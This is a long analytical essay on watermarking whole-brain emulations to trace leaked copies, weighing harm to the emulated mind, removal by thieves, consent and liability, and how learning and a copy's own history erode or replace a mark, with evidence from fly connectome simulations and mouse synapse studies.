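Secret responses raise a different problem, because a response trained into a mind would be part of its mental life. Nasery and colleagues chose ordinary sentences as prompts so that thieves couldn't filter them out. An emulated person would come across such sentences in everyday conversation and find an odd word coming to mind, perhaps hundreds of times, without knowing why. The person might notice the pattern and talk about it. Strange prompts would come up less often, but they are easier for a thief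 to block. An emulation that keeps running would also remember earlier prompts, unlike the networks in these experiments, which answer each one afresh, so its answers could change.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) adds a separate circuit beside the network and leaves the weights unchanged. The circuit takes over the output when an input contains a valid digital signature. In an emulation, such a circuit could respond to the examiner without involving the mind. But the proofs cover only adversaries who can query the network, and a thief who has the file can run the emulation without the circuit.

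## Marking an emulation without changing the mind

A provider of emulations would want to promise the emulated person that a mark changed nothing, and that promise could mean several things.

### What "unchanged" could mean

In the strictest sense, leaving the mind unchanged means that the marked copy produces exactly the same output as the original when given the same input and random numbers. Only marks that don't alter the running program, such as an identifier in the decryption key, can achieve this.

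A slightly looser meaning is that every neuron still fires at the same moments. Almost any change to a parameter fails this test too, because brains amplify small differences. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London and colleagues (2010) recorded from the whisker-touch area of the cortex in anaesthetised rats and estimated that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 extra spikes after two steps and about 22,000 after three. The growth must eventually slow, since neurons share targets and inhibition counteracts it, but by then the activity has diverged from what it would have been without the first extra spike.

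Suppose a mark makes a connection 0.1% stronger. This has no effect until the receiving neuron is so close to its threshold that the extra input makes it fire. With millions or trillions of marked connections, this will happen to some neuron almost immediately, and soon afterwards the marked copy will be firing differently from the original.

The same thing can happen if the provider changes only the computer. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same thousand inputs in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. Few people would think moving an emulation to a new graphics card alters the person, so requiring its activity to stay identical is too strict a standard.

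A provider could instead promise that the marked copy will behave statistically the same as the original. The copy may do different things at a given moment, but it recalls the same events, makes the same choices equally often, reacts as quickly and learns in the same way.

The provider could instead promise that the copy is still the same person. On psychological accounts of identity, somebody remains the same person as long as enough of their memories, intentions and character carry over. A small mark would easily meet that standard, but so might one that erased a month of memories, since people remain the same person after greater losses. On accounts that tie identity to a living body, no emulation is the original person, marked or not. A provider therefore can't use either kind of account to decide how large a mark can be.

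### Comparing a marked copy with the original

The most useful standard is statistical. A marked copy should differ from the original no more than two runs of the original differ from each other. Real synapses often randomly fail to transmit. An emulation that reproduces this needs random numbers, so two runs with different random numbers will diverge even if they start from the same saved state. If an emulation has no randomness, the provider can start each run from a slightly different state to make the runs differ.

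*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes testing the network and the person separately. Network tests measure how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, and how strongly neurons fire together. Tests of the person include mazes, memory for sequences of letters, naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour, and questions about the individual's own past. The aim is to match the original person rather than to score highly, so the emulation of somebody with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

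Checking whether a mark has altered an emulation is easier than comparing an emulation with a living person, as Linssen and Koene want to do. They expect that being uploaded would itself change someone's personality and goals. A provider compares two files instead. It can run both from the same saved moment and ask the two emulations the same questions, and neither will remember having taken the test before.

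Small changes still take many runs to find. Suppose a test score varies between runs of the original with a standard deviation of σ, and the mark shifts the average by δ. To have an 80% chance of noticing the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the provider needs about

*n* = 16σ²/δ²

runs of each copy. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, that is 1,600 runs of each. If the tests take three hours, the provider would put the emulations through 9,600 hours of testing, or 400 days of experience. Finding a shift ten times smaller would take 110 years of it. A marked copy that passes has therefore shown only that any change is smaller than a certain size, and only in the abilities that the provider tested.

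Linssen and Koene accept that even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient, and there is no agreed set. A fly simulation shows how a test can miss a difference. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated a female fly's 172,433 neurons inside a virtual body, and made a second version in which 105 neurons in the smell system had only 15% of their normal output. Untrained flies in both versions found the source of an odour in all 20 runs, so navigation alone did not reveal the difference. After the researchers gave flies a punishment signal with no odour present, none of the 20 flies with the original network reached the odour, while all 20 with the altered network did.

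### What each carrier could do to the mind

The safest place for a mark inside the file is the order in which it lists the neurons or connections. If the software sorts the list before running the emulation, even the rounding errors in the calculations stay the same, but a thief can also erase the mark by sorting the list.

Hiding a mark in the last digits of numbers is nearly as safe. Linssen and Koene note that the standard 64-bit format stores the significant part of a number in 52 binary digits. Overwriting the last ten changes a connection strength by less than one part in four trillion. The emulation's exact activity will still diverge at some point, but no feasible test of behaviour would find the difference. Providers may not have digits to spare, though. Some brain models use eight bits or fewer per value to save memory, and a provider of human emulations, with 100 trillion connections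 to store, would be tempted to do the same. A thief can also erase the mark by rounding the numbers.

A mark is harder to remove from connection strengths, because the thief can't throw them away. They also hold much of what the person remembers. A change that is harmless at one connection could matter if thousands of connections in the same circuit changed in the same direction.

Neuron parameters, such as firing thresholds, are fewer, and each affects everything a neuron does. In the standard fly model, neurons rest at −52 millivolts and fire at −45. Moving the threshold by only 0.1%, or 0.045 millivolts, changes the 7-millivolt gap between rest and firing by 0.6%. Such a mark would also be easy to spot in today's fly simulations, where every neuron has the same threshold.

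A provider could mark an emulation by adding or removing a few weak connections. Adding one would rarely do much. Minnick and colleagues stimulated 15 pathways whose role in fly behaviour is known, and found that a pathway generally had to supply about 2% of its target's input to have any effect. But a neuron that is already close to its threshold can respond to less. Removing a connection is also risky because it may have been part of a memory. Linssen and Koene warn that failing to record synapses during scanning could erase or distort memories, and deleting synapses to make a mark could do the same.

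Planting memories or responses in an emulation deliberately changes the mind. A false memory might also lead to further changes. Someone who remembers a childhood dog that never existed may tell a friend about it, come to think of themselves as a dog person, and get a dog as a result.

### How finely a brain sets its synapses

A brain that does not control its connection strengths very precisely should tolerate small changes to them. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured that precision in the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. They looked for places where one nerve fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses have experienced the same signals, so they should be the same size if experience sets their strength exactly.

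They found 17 such pairs, and the two sizes in each pair were nearly equal. The typical variation within a pair was 8.3% of the mean, while the largest synapses in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, each roughly 17% larger than the last. A synapse could therefore store about 4.7 bits, since 2 to the power of 4.7 is about 26.

A mark that changes each strength by 0.1% would add very little to the natural variation of 8.3%. The squares of independent variations add, so the total would be 8.3006%. But Bartol and colleagues present 26 distinguishable strengths as a minimum. Some of the variation could be measurement error, so the true precision may be higher. They also measured size, which is only a proxy for strength.

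*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) found more room for marks in the mouse visual cortex. The study mapped 1,960 synapses between 334 neurons of one type. Their sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is either small or large and varies continuously around the average for its group. A typical large synapse has about 4.5 times the volume of a typical small one, and one standard deviation within a group corresponds to a factor of about 1.7.

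In 160 cases, two synapses joined the same pair of neurons, often on different branches. If one was in the large group, the other tended to be too, but the remaining, continuous variation in their sizes was uncorrelated. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that whether a synapse is small or large may reflect learning, while spontaneous fluctuations may dominate the continuous variation. If so, a provider could hide a mark in the continuous variation, since most of it would be noise to the brain.

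That inference is risky. A synapse's continuous part still affects how strongly it transmits, whatever caused the variation, and it could store information specific to one branch of the neuron. The two-group pattern disappeared when the researchers included other types of cortical synapse. Neither study changed any synapses to see what would happen.

### Fly models that tolerate changes, and one that does not

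According to Minnick and colleagues, Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model was robust to a 30% change in the constant that sets its connection strengths. In *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a similar model of 138,639 neurons to study how visual neurons respond to tilted bars. When they randomly changed nearly all the model's parameters by up to 10%, the neurons' preferred angles barely moved. At 50%, the preferences became noticeably weaker.

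This evidence supports marking less strongly than it appears to. Liew and colleagues measured the tuning of single neurons, which is not a direct measure of behaviour, and they do not specify whether each neuron received its own random change or all of them shared one. They also set the synaptic constant at 1.5 millivolts, more than five times Shiu and colleagues' value of 0.275. If a model produces sensible results at both settings, it may be too crude to reveal subtle damage.

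The effect of a change also depends on where it falls. Minnick and colleagues deleted neurons from their simulated fly and counted how many of three odour sources it found. It still found 2.5 on average with a random 20% of neurons missing. When they deleted the 1% with the most synapses, it found none, mostly because it could hardly walk.

The strongest warning comes from the fly's compass, a set of neurons that work like a ring and track which way the fly is facing. One patch of the ring is active, and its position represents the heading. When the fly can't see, the patch has to sustain itself, so the active neurons must excite one another just enough to replace the activity that dies away.

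Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, took the wiring of the compass circuit from four flies and trained simulated networks to remember a heading for 40 time steps. The networks were typically wrong by 0.3° to 1.6°. When they multiplied every connection strength by 0.99 or 1.01, the error rose to between 10° and 28°. A 2% change raised it to between 21° and 51°. Random guessing would give an error of 90°.

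To see why, suppose the activity at each step is *k* times what it was at the step before. If *k* is exactly 1, the memory lasts indefinitely. If all the connections become 1% weaker, *k* falls to 0.99, and after 40 steps 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of the activity remains. If they become 1% stronger, it grows to 149%. In the real circuit, the patch can also slide around the ring, which changes the heading. Shiu and colleagues' 30% change was also a uniform scaling, but their main test was whether sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis. A circuit that only has to pass on a signal can tolerate much larger changes than one that has to hold a value steady.

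A mark would not change all the connections in the same direction. It would raise some and lower others at random, and the effects would largely cancel. If a neuron has *N* equally strong inputs and the mark changes each by a fraction ε, up or down, the total input changes by about

ε/√*N*

The compass circuit in one fly has 27,246 connections among 434 neurons, or about 63 inputs per neuron. A uniform 1% change alters each neuron's input by 1%, while a random mark of 0.1% alters it by about 0.013%, or 80 times less. If the error shrinks in proportion, the mark would add between 0.1° and 0.4°, no more than the networks' usual error. The provider could also balance the mark to keep each neuron's total input the same.

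This estimate could be too low. Real inputs differ in strength, so they cancel less well. Uneven changes can also make some headings easier to hold than others, so that the patch drifts towards them. Yad and Nabila gave each synapse its own random change during training, along with other kinds of noise, but did not test small random changes on their finished networks. Their code and wiring data are public, so that test should be easy to run.

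Training with noise made the networks sturdier but less accurate. The table gives the typical error at four noise levels.

| Noise during training | Error with the network's own weights | Error with all weights 5% weaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6° | 67° |
| Quarter strength | 7.9° | 46° |
| Half strength | 11.7° | 25° |
| Full strength | 21.4° | 22° |

A real fly seems to manage with an imperfect compass that its eyes keep correcting. Yad and Nabila analysed recordings from 15 flies and found that the compass's squared error after 40 seconds was about eight times as large in darkness as with a bright landmark. An emulation tuned too perfectly could thus be more fragile than the brain it copies, and the provider would have to measure each emulation's tolerance separately.

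Adding weak connections also disrupted the compass. One public version of the male fly's circuit leaves out many weak connections that another includes. When Yad and Nabila moved their trained networks from the 27,246 connections of the sparser version to the 33,783 of the fuller one, the error rose to between 13° and 74°. A mark would add far fewer than 6,500 connections to so small a circuit, but the result is a reason not to assume that weak connections can be added without harm.

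### Marking only where it matters least

A neuron receives two inputs, each with a strength of 10, that always fire together. If the provider changes the strengths to 10.1 and 9.9, the total is still 20 and the neuron behaves as before. If both become 10.1, the total rises to 20.2. Modellers call a combination of changes stiff if it strongly affects a system's behaviour and sloppy if it has little effect. Raising both strengths is stiff, while raising one and lowering the other is sloppy.

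For a model with many parameters, researchers can find these directions with a table called the Fisher information matrix, *F*. It has a row and a column for every parameter and measures how sensitive the model's behaviour is to changes in each pair. A small set of changes **d** alters the probabilities of the model's behaviours by about

½ **d**ᵀ*F***d**

This formula multiplies every pair of changes by that pair's sensitivity and adds up the results. The eigenvectors of *F* are the directions in which changes act independently, and each eigenvalue measures how stiff its direction is. If one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and another 0.0001, a step of the same size matters a million times more in the stiff direction.

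The crab has a well-studied circuit of this kind, which produces a rhythm that moves food through its stomach. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, modelled the circuit with 31 parameters and searched for all the settings that reproduce a recorded rhythm. They found two very different settings that worked equally well, and a path between them along which the rhythm hardly changed. A step off the path in a stiff direction destroyed the rhythm. When they chose each parameter separately from its own range of workable values, the circuit rarely produced the rhythm. These changes were much larger than a mark would make, but they show that parameter values that are each workable individually can fail in combination.

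To keep a mark out of the stiff directions, the provider draws a random pattern **w**, measures how much of it lies along each stiff direction **v**, and subtracts that part:

**w′** = **w** − Σ (**w**·**v**)**v**

Even if a million of the directions available to a fly's 25.6 million connections were stiff, removing them would lower the detection score used for films by only 2%.

Finding the stiff directions is harder. For 25.6 million parameters, *F* has about 655 trillion entries. Some methods find the stiffest directions without writing out the whole matrix, but they still need a list of behaviours to measure, and a direction is sloppy only with respect to that list. If the two inputs in the example fire separately in an untested situation, strengths of 10.1 and 9.9 are no longer equivalent to 10 and 10. Similarly, if no test covers a particular friend, the connections that store the memory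 of that friend will look sloppy. A provider who therefore made a larger mark there could damage that memory.

A brain may also use its sloppy directions to respond to the world. Ponce-Alvarez, Mochol and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical state transitions and stimulus response evolve along stiff and sloppy parameter*, recorded from the auditory cortex of six anaesthetised rats while playing clicks. The cortex's activity changed along stiff directions as it shifted between more and less synchronised states, while its responses to the clicks ran along sloppy ones. The parameters in this study describe the firing patterns of groups of ten neurons rather than the strengths of synapses, so the parallel is loose.

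Biologists have already marked a living thing by altering parts of its genome that seemed not to matter. In *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome*, Gibson and colleagues (2010) built a bacterial genome of 1.08 million DNA letters and put it into a cell of a related species. To distinguish it from a natural genome, they included four marker sequences, totaling about 4,700 letters, that encoded names, quotations and a web address. Experiments had shown that two of the sites were safe to alter, and the researchers predicted that the other two were. The cells grew and divided, although a single missing letter in an essential gene had earlier delayed the project for weeks.

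The simulated fly has sites like these. Minnick and colleagues' file contains 156,311 connections from a neuron to itself, most of them probably errors in detecting synapses. In the simulation, a signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, and a neuron ignores its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds after firing. So the self-connections do nothing, except in some sensory neurons that lack this pause, and a provider could write any numbers into the inactive ones. But a thief could delete those just as safely, and the makers of the connectome already recommend filtering out self-connections.

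A marked emulation would be harder to check than the bacterium. Gibson and colleagues could see whether the cells grew, but an emulated person could seem normal and still have lost memories. Every copy of the genome also carried the same four markers, whereas a provider who wants to trace leaks has to mark each licensee's copy differently and check every one.

### Consent and who bears the risk

Someone could consent to a mark before having their brain scanned, but the emulations would have to live with it. The provider could also run the unmarked reference copy and ask for its consent. But that copy would be deciding for others, since each licensee's copy would get a different mark and become a separate person once it ran.

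For a mark in the connection strengths, this consent could be reasonably well informed. The provider can explain that it will change each strength by about 0.1% at random, and describe the test results, without revealing the pattern. It can't be as open about a planted memory. If the emulation knows which memory is false, it can tell the licensee where the mark is. If it doesn't know, it has agreed to hold a false belief about its own life that it can't correct. A person might still accept that in return for protection against theft. Animals can't consent, so whoever oversees the research has to decide for them.

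The provider gets most of the benefit from a mark, although the emulated person also gains if it deters thieves. The emulation bears almost all the risk of an undetected change, and that risk grows with the number of copies. If each mark had a 1% chance of doing harm that the tests missed, the chance that at least one of 32 copies was harmed would be about 27%.

A copy harmed by its mark might never find out. It has no unmarked version of itself to compare with, and its memory of what it used to be like is stored in the same altered numbers. A licensee sees only its own copy. The provider has both versions but little incentive to look for damage, which is a reason to have somebody independent run the tests. Linssen and Koene call for clear rules on liability for defects in an emulation, and suggest that the operator could be culpable for those that arise in uploading or from running the emulation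 at too low a fidelity. The case for holding the provider liable is stronger when a mark causes the defect, because the provider made that change deliberately and for its own purposes.

Compensation would not restore what the mark had damaged. The provider knows the pattern and could subtract it, but by then the emulation may have spent years learning with the altered connections. Changing them back would edit its mind again, and the emulation might refuse.

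## Whether a mark survives editing and the emulation's own learning

A licensee who plans to leak an emulation may try to remove its mark first. An honest licensee also changes the file when converting it for another computer or letting the emulation learn. Evidence on whether the mark would survive these changes comes from cryptographic theory, fly simulations and measurements of mouse synapses.

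### Why a thief can remove a mark that changes nothing

The least intrusive mark would change how a program is written but not what it does. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001) that a thief can remove any such mark if an indistinguishability obfuscator exists. This tool rewrites a program into an unreadable one that does the same thing. If two programs have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

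An obfuscator with unlimited time could go through all programs of a given length in alphabetical order and return the first one that computes the same function as the original. It would return identical results for any two equivalent programs of that length, so nothing about how either was written would survive. Sorting the connection table in an emulation file has the same effect on a small scale. The proof, however, needs an obfuscator that works quickly.

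1. The provider marks a program P. The marked version, M, computes the same function but may be longer.
2. The thief runs the obfuscator on M and leaks the result.
3. Suppose somebody had instead padded P with useless instructions until it was as long as M, and obfuscated that. The examiner would find no mark in the result, because nobody had put one there.
4. M and the padded P have the same length and function, so no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.
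5. The examiner's mark reader is an efficient test. If it found the mark in the leaked program, it would tell the two apart, which step 4 rules out.

The thief doesn't need to know the original program or where the mark was. The theorem rules out even a mark that only occasionally survives a thief's attempt to remove it.

Its condition probably holds. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed how to build an obfuscator whose security rests on four widely studied assumptions. Obfuscating a petabyte file is still far from practical, but a thief who can remove the mark just by sorting a table doesn't need obfuscation.

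Step 4 fails if the mark changes the program's answer to even one input. Barak and colleagues noticed this and suggested that a provider could change the answer at a random input, then use an obfuscator to hide the change. Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2015), in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, proved that a mark of this general kind works for certain cryptographic programs, including pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to turn each input into an output that looks random. The marked copy errs so rarely that a user would never notice. If obfuscation is possible, a thief can't produce an unmarked program that gives the right answers on even a small fraction of inputs.

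Neither result settles whether a mark in an emulation would survive editing. A mark in the connection strengths changes what the program computes, so Barak and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. The proof by Cohen and colleagues relies on features of cryptography that a mind lacks. A wrong output from a pseudorandom function looks as random as a right one, so a thief can't spot it. The thief also can't risk introducing errors, because an encryption key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. By contrast, an emulation with small errors throughout may still be usable.

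Obfuscation alone would not protect someone who leaked an emulation with marked strengths. The rewritten program might no longer contain a list of strengths to compare with the reference copy, but it would still behave exactly like the leaker's licensed copy. Because tiny differences in strength soon change which neurons fire, an examiner who could control the program's inputs and random numbers could run all 32 licensed copies the same way and look for an exact match. To avoid a match, the thief has to change what the emulation does, at least slightly.

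### What the mind tolerates from a thief

A thief trying to remove the mark can easily make any slight change that the mind would tolerate from the provider. This is the symmetry problem. If no test can detect that the provider has changed every connection strength by 0.1%, no test is likely to detect a thief doing the same. The thief can also make larger changes, because he has made no promises to the emulated person and may accept a damaged copy.

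The provider knows the mark's secret pattern, but the thief doesn't. Suppose a thief with one copy guesses whether the mark raised or lowered the strength of each connection, and makes the opposite change. About half the guesses will be right and erase the mark at those connections, but the rest will double it, so on average the mark stays as strong as before.

Random edits fail for the same reason, and the detection score used for films shows by how much:

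*z* = *a*√*N*/σ

Here *a* is the size of the mark, σ the typical size of the thief's edits and *N* the number of marked connections. For a fly with 25.6 million connections, √*N* is about 5,060. If the mark changes each strength by 0.1% and the thief then changes each by a random 5%, the score is 5,060 × 0.1/5, or about 100. To lower the score to 6, the threshold used earlier, the thief would have to change each strength by about 84%. In Liew and colleagues' fly model, random changes of 50% noticeably weakened the tuning of visual neurons.

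In a human emulation with 100 trillion connections, √*N* is 10 million and the same mark would score 200,000. The provider could make the mark far fainter. A change of one part in 20 million would still score 10 after 5% edits, if the file stored numbers that precisely. Alternatively, the provider could keep the 0.1% change and make it at only 250,000 connections, or one in every 400 million. (Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, put the number of human synapses ten times higher, which would raise the score for a fully marked brain by a factor of about three.)

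These scores are for recognising one long pattern. A collusion-resistant payload is more demanding because the provider must divide the connections among the payload's positions. The table uses the 210,000-position Tardos code for ten colluders, again with a 0.1% mark and 5% edits.

| | Fly | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 25.6 million | 100 trillion |
| Score for the whole pattern | 100 | 200,000 |
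| Connections per position | 120 | 480 million |
| Score per position | 0.2 | 440 |
| Bits the examiner reads correctly | 59% | practically all |

With only 59% of the bits right, the examiner of the fly could still catch a laboratory that acted alone, by comparing the whole file with each laboratory's whole payload. Two payloads in a Tardos code differ at about a quarter of their positions, and over all those positions the leaker would score about 50 standard deviations above any innocent laboratory. But ten colluders would probably escape, because misreading 41% of the bits would cut their average score from 6,800 points in the earlier example to about 1,200, below the threshold of 4,200.

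A provider of fly emulations could settle for the shorter code that withstands three colluders. The score would then be 1.7 per position, and the examiner would read 95% of the bits correctly. A provider of human emulations doesn't need the shorter code, because even with a mark of 0.001%, the examiner would misread only about one of the 210,000 bits.

All these figures assume that the examiner has a reference copy and can match each neuron in the leaked file to the same neuron in that copy, and that the edits are unrelated to the secret pattern. The edits don't have to be random. If a thief weakens every connection by 5%, the effect still cancels out across the pattern's pluses and minuses.

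Edits aimed at the mark are more dangerous. Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, trained an image classifier to give a set answer whenever a picture contained the word "TEST". Ordinary fine-tuning erased this response after changing the weights by 14% of their overall size, but a 3% change was enough when its direction was chosen to erase the response. Gan and colleagues knew the trigger, and a thief who discovered a behavioural mark's trigger could aim edits in the same way. A random pattern in the connection strengths has no trigger to discover, but a thief could use a second marked copy or a published connectome to work out where to aim.

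### Rounding, reordering and refitting

A faint mark is hard to hide in today's fly simulations because they base each connection's strength on a whole number of synapses. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports 125 million synapses in the male fly, or about five for each of its 25.6 million connections. A 0.1% mark would turn a 5 into 5.005 or 4.995. Anyone who sees such numbers will guess that the original was 5 and can restore it by rounding. Rounding works on every connection with fewer than 500 synapses, which is nearly all of them.

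The provider could instead add or remove whole synapses. One synapse is 20% of a typical connection's strength, which would be a drastic change, but only 2% of the strength of a connection with 50 synapses. Suppose the provider adds or removes one synapse at each of 10,000 connections with about 50 synapses. Edits of 5% would change each connection by about 2.5 synapses, so the score would be √10,000/2.5, or 40.

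Rounding does much less harm if the original strengths were not already round numbers. Suppose the strengths are spread evenly along a scale and a thief rounds each to the nearest whole number. A strength of 7.4999 becomes 7, but if the mark has raised it to 7.5001, it becomes 8. Few strengths lie so close to a boundary, but those that do move by a whole step, so on average the mark keeps its full size. The rounding error adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 steps. If a step were 10% of a typical strength, a 0.1% mark across the fly would still score about 175. An emulation whose strengths came from fine physical measurements would have this protection, but one built from synapse counts would not, because counts are already whole numbers.

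A licensee may also round the connection strengths for practical reasons. Wang and colleagues moved an earlier fly brain model, with about 140,000 neurons and 15 million connections, onto Loihi 2, an Intel chip that imitates networks of neurons. The original strengths ranged from −2,405 to 1,897, but the researchers stored them as whole numbers between −256 and 255 and capped the few that lay outside this range. The chip's memories were also too small to list every connection separately, since one neuron received connections from 10,356 others. Many of those connections had identical strengths, so the researchers stored each distinct strength once per receiving neuron, and no neuron then needed more than 165 entries. A faint mark that made every strength slightly different would have defeated this compression. An engineer fitting a marked emulation onto such a chip would therefore have good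 reason to round the strengths, which would remove the mark even if the engineer didn't know it was there.

The conversion also renumbered the neurons, as software does whenever it redistributes a network over many processors. A thief could do the same on purpose. Neuron 5,000 in the leaked file would then probably be a different cell from neuron 5,000 in the reference copy. If the examiner matched neurons by number, the score would collapse, as it does when a film's picture shifts sideways.

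Wiring makes this fairly easy to undo. The neuron with 10,356 inputs has more than any other, so the examiner can find it whatever its new number. Other neurons will have a unique combination of inputs and outputs. Once the examiner has identified some of them, their partners become easier to identify, because few neurons receive signals from the same three known cells and send them to the same two others. The examiner can continue this way until only nearly identical neurons remain. The thief can make this harder by adding and deleting connections, but would have to change many of them. Berg and colleagues matched 7,205 types of neuron between a male and a female fly, whose brains differ far more than two copies of one brain, but they could also use the neurons' shapes, which an emulation file may not contain.

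A thief might leak only part of the brain, such as its visual system. The score depends on how many marked connections remain. With a 0.1% mark and 5% edits, it stays above 6 as long as at least 90,000 remain, or 0.35% of those in the fly. In a human emulation, fewer than a hundred neurons would together receive that many inputs. Identifying a colluder from such a fragment would be much harder, because most positions in the payload would have at most one connection left.

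Refitting is a more serious threat. The thief runs the emulation, records what its neurons do, discards the connection strengths and searches for new ones that produce the same activity. Gonçalves and colleagues' work on the crab's stomach circuit suggests why this might work, since very different settings produced almost the same rhythm. The new strengths would match the old ones only in the combinations that strongly affect behaviour. Refitting could therefore change the mark if the provider had followed the advice to place it only where it affects behaviour least.

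How practical it is to remove the mark by refitting the emulation's connection strengths to recorded activity depends on where the thief starts. If the thief starts from the marked strengths and adjusts them slightly, the combinations of strengths that have little effect on behaviour barely change, so the mark stays. Starting from scratch removes the mark, but the thief must then recover trillions of numbers from the recording. Memories that the emulation never used during the recording would leave little trace in it, so the refitted copy would lack them. This may not matter for a circuit of a few dozen neurons, but the refitted copy of a person would be only a rough imitation.

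Somebody with access to the original microscope images could reconstruct a new, unmarked emulation from them. A provider who wants to trace copies therefore has to guard the raw images as closely as the reference copy. For experiments where any fly would do, a thief could also scan a different fly.

### How fast learning wears a mark away

Living brains are the best guide to how fast learning would change the marked connections. In *Multiplicative Dynamics Underlie the Emergence of the Log-Normal Distribution of Spine Sizes*, Loewenstein, Kuras and Rumpel (2011) measured dendritic spines in the auditory cortex of adult mice through a small window in the skull. Dendritic spines are tiny bumps on a neuron that carry most of its excitatory synapses and grow as those synapses strengthen. The researchers photographed the same branches every four days for 20 days and analysed 579 spines that were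 present throughout. About 70% of these changed size by at least 50%.

The researchers described these changes with a model that has two parts. Each spine's size, on a logarithmic scale, wanders randomly around an average, and any departure from that average gradually fades. About 70% of the variation fades slowly, shrinking by a factor of *e* (2.72) in 212 days. The remaining 30% takes only 2.87 days. If the emulation's synapses treated a mark like any other departure from the average, the share left after *t* days would be

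0.70 *e*^(−*t*/212) + 0.30 *e*^(−*t*/2.87)

The random changes also add noise. The table combines the two effects for a 0.1% mark on every connection, assuming no tampering by a thief. It applies the mouse rates to both brains, although nobody has shown that fly or human synapses change at the same speed.

| Time the copy has run | Typical change in a strength | Share of the mark left | Score, fly | Score, human |
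|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 times | 91% | 15 | 30,000 |
| 20 days | 1.8 times | 64% | 5 | 10,000 |
| 1 year | 2.6 times | 13% | 0.7 | 1,300 |
| 4 years | 2.8 times | 0.07% | under 0.01 | 7 |

One day of ordinary life would damage the mark more than a thief's 5% edits. The fly's score would fall below 6 after about ten days, while a human mark would remain readable for about four years. The four-year figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from 20 days of observation and excludes the mice's disappearing spines.

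The table also depends on the examiner having the reference copy to subtract. Without it, the fly's score on the day of delivery would be only about 7, even if nobody had edited the file, because spine sizes in these mice varied so much.

Some synapses may keep a mark longer than others. In Loewenstein and colleagues' data, the typical change in a spine's size was proportional to that size. *In Vivo Volume Dynamics of Dendritic Spines in the Neocortex* found instead that, in the mouse visual cortex, the typical change grew with the spine's volume to the power of two-thirds. By that rule, a spine eight times as large changes four times as much in absolute terms but only half as much relative to its size. The provider could then preserve the mark better by putting it in the largest synapses, though these may also matter most to memory.

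Synapses also vanish, and their marks go with them. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015), in *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, followed spines in the hippocampus of live mice for up to 14 weeks. Their microscope could not separate spines very close together, so a surviving spine could hide the loss of its neighbour. After correcting for this, they found that the data best fitted a single population of impermanent spines with an average lifetime of about ten days. In the neocortex, by contrast, their analysis of earlier data suggested that about 60% of spines were stable over very long periods. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* later reported rapid turnover over four days in living mice, observed with a sharper microscope.

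With an average lifetime of ten days, only 5% of the marked synapses in the hippocampus would remain after a month. The score grows with the square root of the number of marked synapses, so this loss alone would cut it to 22% of its starting value. A provider would do better to mark the neocortex, where losing 40% of the synapses would leave 77% of the score.

Learning does not wear away the mark in a copy that nobody runs. A thief who passes on the file as delivered passes on the whole mark. In the standard fly model, the connection strengths don't change even when the emulation runs. To wear the mark away by learning, the thief would have to run the emulation for years of its own time. On hardware ten times faster than a biological brain, four years would take about five months. The thief would have kept a person running only to hide a theft, and that person would have four more years of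 memories.

### Identifying a copy by its own history

The same changes that wear a mark away also make each copy different. If two laboratories start with the same emulated person, and one teaches her Portuguese while the other has her play chess, the two copies will form different memories and their synapses will change in different ways. Attardo and colleagues think the wiring between two regions of the hippocampus is unlikely ever to return to the same configuration, because there are so many synapses and so few of the possible connections exist at any one time. A copy's history may therefore identify it even if the provider never added a mark.

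To use this, the provider needs to know how each licensed copy has changed. Suppose every laboratory sends back a saved copy 20 days after delivery, and one of them leaks its emulation 20 days later. For each connection, the examiner predicts the strength from the reference copy alone, then measures how far the saved and leaked copies depart from that prediction. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, the departures in two copies from the same laboratory have a correlation of about 0.43. The correlation between laboratories would be close to zero if their emulations had unrelated experiences.

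The score is now the correlation times √*N*, so 200 connections are enough to reach a score of 6. If a year passes between the saved copy and the leak, the correlation falls to about 0.07 and the examiner needs about 7,600 connections. A deliberate 0.1% mark would need about two billion connections after a year of running. The changes the mind itself has accumulated are hundreds of times as large as the mark.

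Each laboratory would need to send back only a sample of its copy's connection strengths. A sample of 10,000 would fill about 100 kilobytes and reveal very little about what the emulation had been thinking. The provider would have to choose the sample and collect it through its own software, because a laboratory that planned a leak could otherwise send false numbers. Regular samples could also date the theft. If a leaked copy shares the changes in one laboratory's copy up to May but not those from June, somebody probably took it between the May and June samples.

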